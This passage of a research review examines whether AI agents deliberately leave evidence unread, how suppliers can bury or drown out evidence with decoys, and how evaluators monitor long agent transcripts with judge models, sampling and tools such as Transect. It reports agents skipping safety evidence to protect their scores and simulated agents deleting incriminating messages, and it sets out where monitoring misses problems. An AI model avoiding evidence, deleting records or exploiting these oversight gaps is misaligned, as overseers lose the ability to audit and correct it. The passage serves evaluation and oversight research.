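Deducting points for reading had the largest effect on how often models inspected the evidence. The duty to fix problems had much less effect once the prompt no longer mentioned delay or cancellation. With the duty alone and no deduction, o3 inspected the evidence 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 96% of the time. With a 60-point deduction, adding the duty alone raised the inspection rates of two models, GPT-5.5 from 33% to 47% and Opus 4.8 from 72% to 92%. If these models had been avoiding the duty, their rates should have fallen.

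Tafveez concludes that models skipped evidence mainly because of its cost and the threat to their points, not because they preferred to stay ignorant. This seems right for three of the four models, but the result for o3 should still worry an overseer. Once a finding could cancel the project, o3 skipped the safety evidence 60% of the time, even though reading it was free. The consequences of reading changed whether o3 read, which is avoidance as defined above, even if o3 was protecting its score rather than escaping a duty.

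But o3 was not hiding anything from an overseer. Nobody had asked it to inspect the evidence, and the prompt set out the decision as a calculation in points. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had inspected less in them before, so the percentages are not typical rates. Newer models may behave differently.

The models' explanations do not settle the question. A model that classified the reasons they gave for skipping records found none that treated ignorance as an advantage, but the explanations often left out things that had affected the decision. In a set of cases where models had skipped vague background records, Tafveez changed the prompt to say the files might contain a report. This changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned it.

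Other tests have found agents reading too much. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents office tasks that they could complete without seeing unrelated personal data. Some tasks included unneeded files with sensitive words in their names or warnings not to read them. Across all the tasks, the agents took in personal data they did not need in 7% to 52% of cases. The study did not test the same file under different names, so the results do not show whether a worrying name attracts or deters an agent.

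### Whether agents know when not to look

To avoid evidence deliberately, an agent has to consider the consequences of reading before it reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, November 2026) used 60 short puzzles about time travel to test whether agents do this.

In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon head for a parade and has to gather at the correct gate. There is a 70% chance that someone forgot to load the head onto the van. The agent can travel back one day, load the head itself and tell the troupe which gate to use. Before it leaves, it may read some records, but whatever it reads stays true. A parade notice names the gate, and reading it does no harm. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head is still in the hall. If the agent sees the head there, it can no longer load it. An agent that reads the notice and ignores the photo always succeeds, while one that looks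 at the photo succeeds only 30% of the time.

Zhang ran 30 puzzles with a trap like the photo, 12 times per model and version. In one version, reading never limited what the agent could change. Another version added one sentence after the rule to remind the agent that reading a record can make some changes impossible. A further version put the same reminder under every record, including the harmless ones. The table gives percentages.

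| Model | Read the trap when it was harmless | Read it when it did harm | With one reminder | With a reminder on every record | Success without reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48 | 39 | 27 | 6 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 56 | 27 | 1 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 45 |

Perfect play would have succeeded 91% of the time, and only DeepSeek Flash came close to that without help. Sonnet 5.5 read the trap more often when it did harm than when it was harmless.

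Haiku 5.5, Luna and Sonnet 5.5 understood the rule. After seeing a record that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make the change, and when Sonnet tried, it nearly always predicted that it would fail. In one puzzle, Haiku worked out that it had a 60% chance of success if it read nothing, and that it would fail if the record showed the wrong thing. It had all the numbers it needed to compare the two options but did not compare them, and it read the record, which cut its chance to 30%.

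In the puzzles that also contained a record they needed, these three models still read that record at least 95% of the time, so the reminder on every record did not simply make them read less. Since the reminder did not identify the trap, the models must have identified it themselves.

Most of the models often failed to consider the consequences of reading a record, which makes unprompted avoidance less likely. But three of them could avoid the right record almost every time when a reminder next to each record prompted them to consider those consequences. A label such as "contents must be reported" on each file in a real folder might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

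The study shows that an agent can avoid reading something, but not that it would do so to hide evidence, because leaving the trap unread was the correct choice and there was no overseer to deceive. The puzzles are small and artificial, and how often a model reads the trap depends on how the rule is worded. Sonnet 5.5 read it 56% of the time under the original wording and 77% after Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning.

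No published study appears to have shown an agent deliberately leaving evidence unread to keep it from an overseer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) does describe simulations in which agents read incriminating messages and then deleted them on a chief executive's orders. Deleting a message leaves a tool call in the transcript, but choosing not to open a file may leave no trace. Few researchers have looked for deliberate avoidance, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it does not happen.

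### Hiding evidence behind page one

People who supply documents to an agent can also use its reading habits to hide evidence, even if the agent has no motive to avoid it. The disclosure argument assumes that an auditor reads whatever the other side discloses. If the auditor's agent reads only the first page of results, the other side can disclose everything and put the damaging document on page 40.

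*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works in simulated online shops. Each task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. Each shop had a neutral version and a biased version, which favoured other products through sponsored slots, biased rankings, late fees and similar devices. In both versions, every fact about the products was true and the agent could find it before buying. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% of the time in the biased ones.

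The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of the neutral runs and in none of the 50 biased runs. In all 50, it stopped at the first page, having looked at 24 products, or about 1% of the list, and bought an acceptable one. In a further 100 runs on the same tasks, it never went past page three.

A general inability to handle long lists doesn't explain this, because the list was just as long in the neutral shops. An agent that stops after finding a few acceptable options does well if the first page is a fair selection, but whoever controls the order can bias it.

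A prominent position also changed how agents judged a product they had seen. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top and changed nothing else. The agent then looked at the product in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

Prompting GPT-5.6 Sol to search widely and check its decision before buying helped only a little, and it succeeded in 13% of the hardest tasks. It succeeded in 80% when the harness made it write down the user's requirements first and gave it a tool for checking that its search was complete. With the checking tool alone, it succeeded in 67%.

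Shops differ from case files, and the hardest set has only five tasks. But a supplier of documents often controls their order, names and folders, just as a shop controls its rankings. An overseer can reduce that control by shuffling the files before the agent starts.

### Decoys that use up an agent's effort

An attacker or defender can also exploit an agent's reading habits by planting decoys that are more interesting to read. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, developed this as a defence against attackers who use agents to find security holes in software. In 300 runs without decoys, agents suspected an average of 32 holes per run and started to check 24 of them. Checking a hole took 11 times as long as suspecting it, so time spent on a false lead left less for the real ones.

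The program RedHerring adds code that looks like a known type of security hole but is harmless. The dangerous-looking part runs only if an input solves an equation that has no solution. The defender can quickly prove that there is no solution by using two secret prime numbers, but someone who has only the code faces a very hard mathematical problem.

The researchers added five decoys to each of 70 test cases and gave five models the same time and step limits as for the original code. The models found 39% to 60% fewer real holes. They used 31% to 52% of their output tokens on the decoys, and the models that used a larger share had larger drops in the number of real holes they found. In one run, Qwen3.8-Flash wrote that it suspected a red herring, but kept returning to it and submitted five failed attempts to trigger it.

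Warning the agent did not solve the problem. When the prompt said there might be decoys, Qwen3.8-Flash spent less effort on them but still found 37% fewer real holes than it did with the same warning and no decoys. The warning also made it find fewer holes in code that had no decoys, perhaps because it dismissed some real ones as fake.

Someone hiding something from an auditor's agent could distract it by filling a case file with alarming but harmless incidents that take a long time to rule out. Coverage would not reveal this, because an agent can open every file and still spend half its effort on five of them. The auditor should also check how much effort went into each file. If a few files took up much of the run and led to no findings, the auditor can ask who wrote them and what the agent didn't have time to check.

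## When evaluators also read only part of the record

All these checks require someone to read the transcript, which may be too long to read in full. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluation runs that use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task. An evaluator with a long record searches it, samples it or gives it to a model, just as the agent did with the original files. The evaluator's findings then depend on what the evaluator left unread. Checking this requires a record of the evaluator's own reading, which may also be too long to read in full.

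### How little of the record people read

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use figures Anthropic has published on monitoring its internal agents to calculate how many transcripts people read. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of these, after models have filtered and summarised them. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. A problem the monitors miss will not reach a person this way.

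Evaluators who search transcripts miss things for the same reasons agents do. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated why models had done badly on a set of hacking challenges. Some agents had declined to carry out key steps, so the researchers searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals but missed clear ones that used different words, the same problem the paralegals had when they searched for "accident" in 1985.

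Other evaluators closely read only the parts that seem important. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a system that looks for the step where a search agent went wrong in failed runs that average 65,100 tokens. A model proposes some likely steps, and the system extracts a window of text around each. If none of the proposals is right, the windows may not contain the mistake.

### The case for reading transcripts anyway

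Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators need transcripts because a score shows whether an agent succeeded but not how. An agent may have found the answer online, or taken a dangerous step before reaching a correct result. Two agents can give the same honest answer even if one first considered deceiving its evaluators.

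They tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a customer service simulation with 50 tasks. Very low scores on some tasks made them suspicious, and the transcripts helped them find the cause. Half of the tasks contained errors or ambiguities. With those tasks removed, agents completed an average of 40.0% of the remaining tasks on all five attempts, compared with 20.8% of the full set.

Kirgis and colleagues also consider the objection that using models to read transcripts leads to an infinite regress, because someone then has to evaluate those models too. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed stretch of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be useful as a judge that labels transcripts. They claim only that transcripts provide valuable evidence at a reasonable cost.

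The reply works well for behaviour that shows up in one place, such as a refusal. It is weaker when the judge has to decide where to look or establish that something never happened. Their own judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were false alarms. Newer models may do better.

### Transect and a 13-million-token run

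The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs released a tool in October 2026 that makes long transcripts easier to check. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe its five stages:

1. **Ingest**: convert the logs to a common format and number the model outputs, or turns, in order.
2. **Select**: choose a task and one or more attempts at it.
3. **Scan**: extract recorded events, such as compactions and token counts, with a program, and have judges label what the agent was doing.
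4. **Store**: put the results into tables.
5. **Render**: produce a report with a timeline, in which every label links back to the turns it describes.

With these links, a reviewer can compare a label with the original text and does not have to trust the judge.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to research a machine-learning question and write a paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent delegated through 79 subagent deployments. A judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs as one of ten research activities or "other", and labelled only two as "hypothesising". The agent may have hypothesised little, or the judge may have missed it because each output could have only one label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

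These activity labels cover only the main agent. A separate judge labelled the subagents from the instructions they received, so a subagent told to survey the literature would get that label even if it spent its whole run debugging. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the timeline looks complete even though no judge classified what the subagents did.

Transect's default settings also leave out part of the record. Unless the user chooses which attempts to analyse, Transect selects the earliest successful one, so an evaluator who keeps this setting will usually not see the failures. Its built-in judge of the main agent's activity receives message excerpts of up to 300 characters, although the custom judge in this case read each output in full. Users can change both settings.

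### How an analyst's choices affect the findings

Pilditch and colleagues warn that an evaluator's choices can change the result even when each is reasonable. The evaluator chooses the judge model, the rubric (the instructions for assigning labels) and the unit of analysis, such as a tool call, a passage of reasoning or a series of actions. Without a way to check how these choices affect the result, they write, evaluation tools risk "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

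CAISI (2025), a US government centre that tests AI models, had three models review transcripts for cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. It reported the cases where the average rating was at least 5. A cut-off of 4 or 7 could have changed the amount of cheating it reported from the same transcripts.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of freedom in social science. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. By choosing among the models and a few versions of the prompt, an analyst could make an effect appear for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. These rates come from older models and may not apply to agent transcripts, but evaluators of agents make the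 same kinds of choices.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the record it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs of a simulated support desk. When the faults left the final reply unchanged, a small judge model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. But it flagged the fault-free versions, which contained the same request and reply, just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the model flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 fault-free runs. An evaluator who reported only the 34% to 76% rates would have credited the judge with finding faults in steps it never saw.

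### Why agreement between judges is not enough

The judge in the Transect case labelled each output five times and gave 81.7% of them the same label every time. Its labels are therefore fairly stable, but they may not be correct. A judge that always picks the first of two answers would also be perfectly consistent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large tests in which repeated judgements agreed above 0.95 even though the judges were systematically biased.

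Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both flagged the same 29 airline tasks. GPT-5 had found only 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, so Kirgis and colleagues had judged at least six of the 29 sound.

Comparing the judges' labels with a person's blind reading gives better evidence. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, the author read 100 episodes without knowing the judges' labels. Half of them had been flagged by at least one judge. The two judges agreed well with the author on whether an agent had denied an action it had just taken, scoring 0.81 and 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was at most 0.09 on whether the agent had misled the customer about the status of a request, so the author did not interpret those labels.

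### Where the regress can stop

If a second model checks the first, someone still has to check the second. The chain of checks can stop at a step that another person can repeat in full, either because a program does it or because it involves little reading.

**Counts made by a program** are the simplest case. The coverage calculation covers the whole transcript and gives the same result each time. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) uses a similar method on questions with numerical answers. A program checks whether the agent computed the right value, whether any tool result showed it to the agent, and whether the agent answered with it. These checks distinguish an agent that never saw the evidence from one that saw it and ignored it. The method needs a known value to search for, and it cannot find events that the harness did not record.

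A person who reads **randomly selected turns** can find problems that a program cannot recognise. Suppose an evaluator divides the 13 million tokens, including the subagents' work, into 13,000 segments of 1,000 tokens. A person reads 300 of them at random, which might take two working days, and finds no problems. By the rule of three, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the segments, or about 130, contain a problem.

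The sample is unlikely to reveal an event that happened only once. If the agent deleted an important log in one segment, the chance that the sample included that segment is 300/13,000, or 2.3%. The limit of 1% also applies only to problems that a reader can recognise within one segment. If an agent promises in one segment to read every file and skips half of them in others, each segment may look fine on its own.

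Readers also miss problems. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many clean transcripts an evaluator needs to rule out a flaw that affects 5% or more of transcripts. A perfect reader would need about 60, people who catch 80% of the flaws about 75, and an automated reader that catches half about 120. In tests, their own automated readers caught between 17% and 93% of flaws, depending on the model and the type of flaw. At 17%, an evaluator would need about 350 clean transcripts. For the 300 segments, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25% if the reader catches 80% of problems.

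**Fixing choices before seeing the transcripts** makes it harder for evaluators to pick a method because of the result it gives. But Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to read some transcripts first, because it is hard to write a good rubric for behaviour they have never seen. Evaluators can do both by exploring one set of transcripts and testing on another. Mohl and colleagues did this, and made no further changes to their automated readers before the test.

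The plan should specify the judge model, rubric, unit of analysis, cut-offs, sample size and which attempts the evaluator will analyse. Baumann and colleagues also recommend reporting every configuration the researchers tried. The rubric can still be bad, but fixing the plan in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing a rubric because it gave a convenient answer.

**A coverage statement for the evaluator's own review** tells others what remains unchecked. For the Transect case, it could look like this:

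| Part of the record | How Pilditch and colleagues reviewed it |
|---|---|
| 580 outputs of the main agent | Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each one five times |
| Work of the subagents | a model labelled it from their instructions; programs counted tokens and traced shared files |
| 922 records of one session reading a file that another had written | rules assigned a purpose to 150 and a model to 214; 558 remained unclear |
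| Turns read by a person | some, but no number given |

The first row also shows that the judge was the same model as the agent, so the two may have the same blind spots. Someone checking this review could start by having a different model, or a person, read a random sample of the subagents' own outputs.
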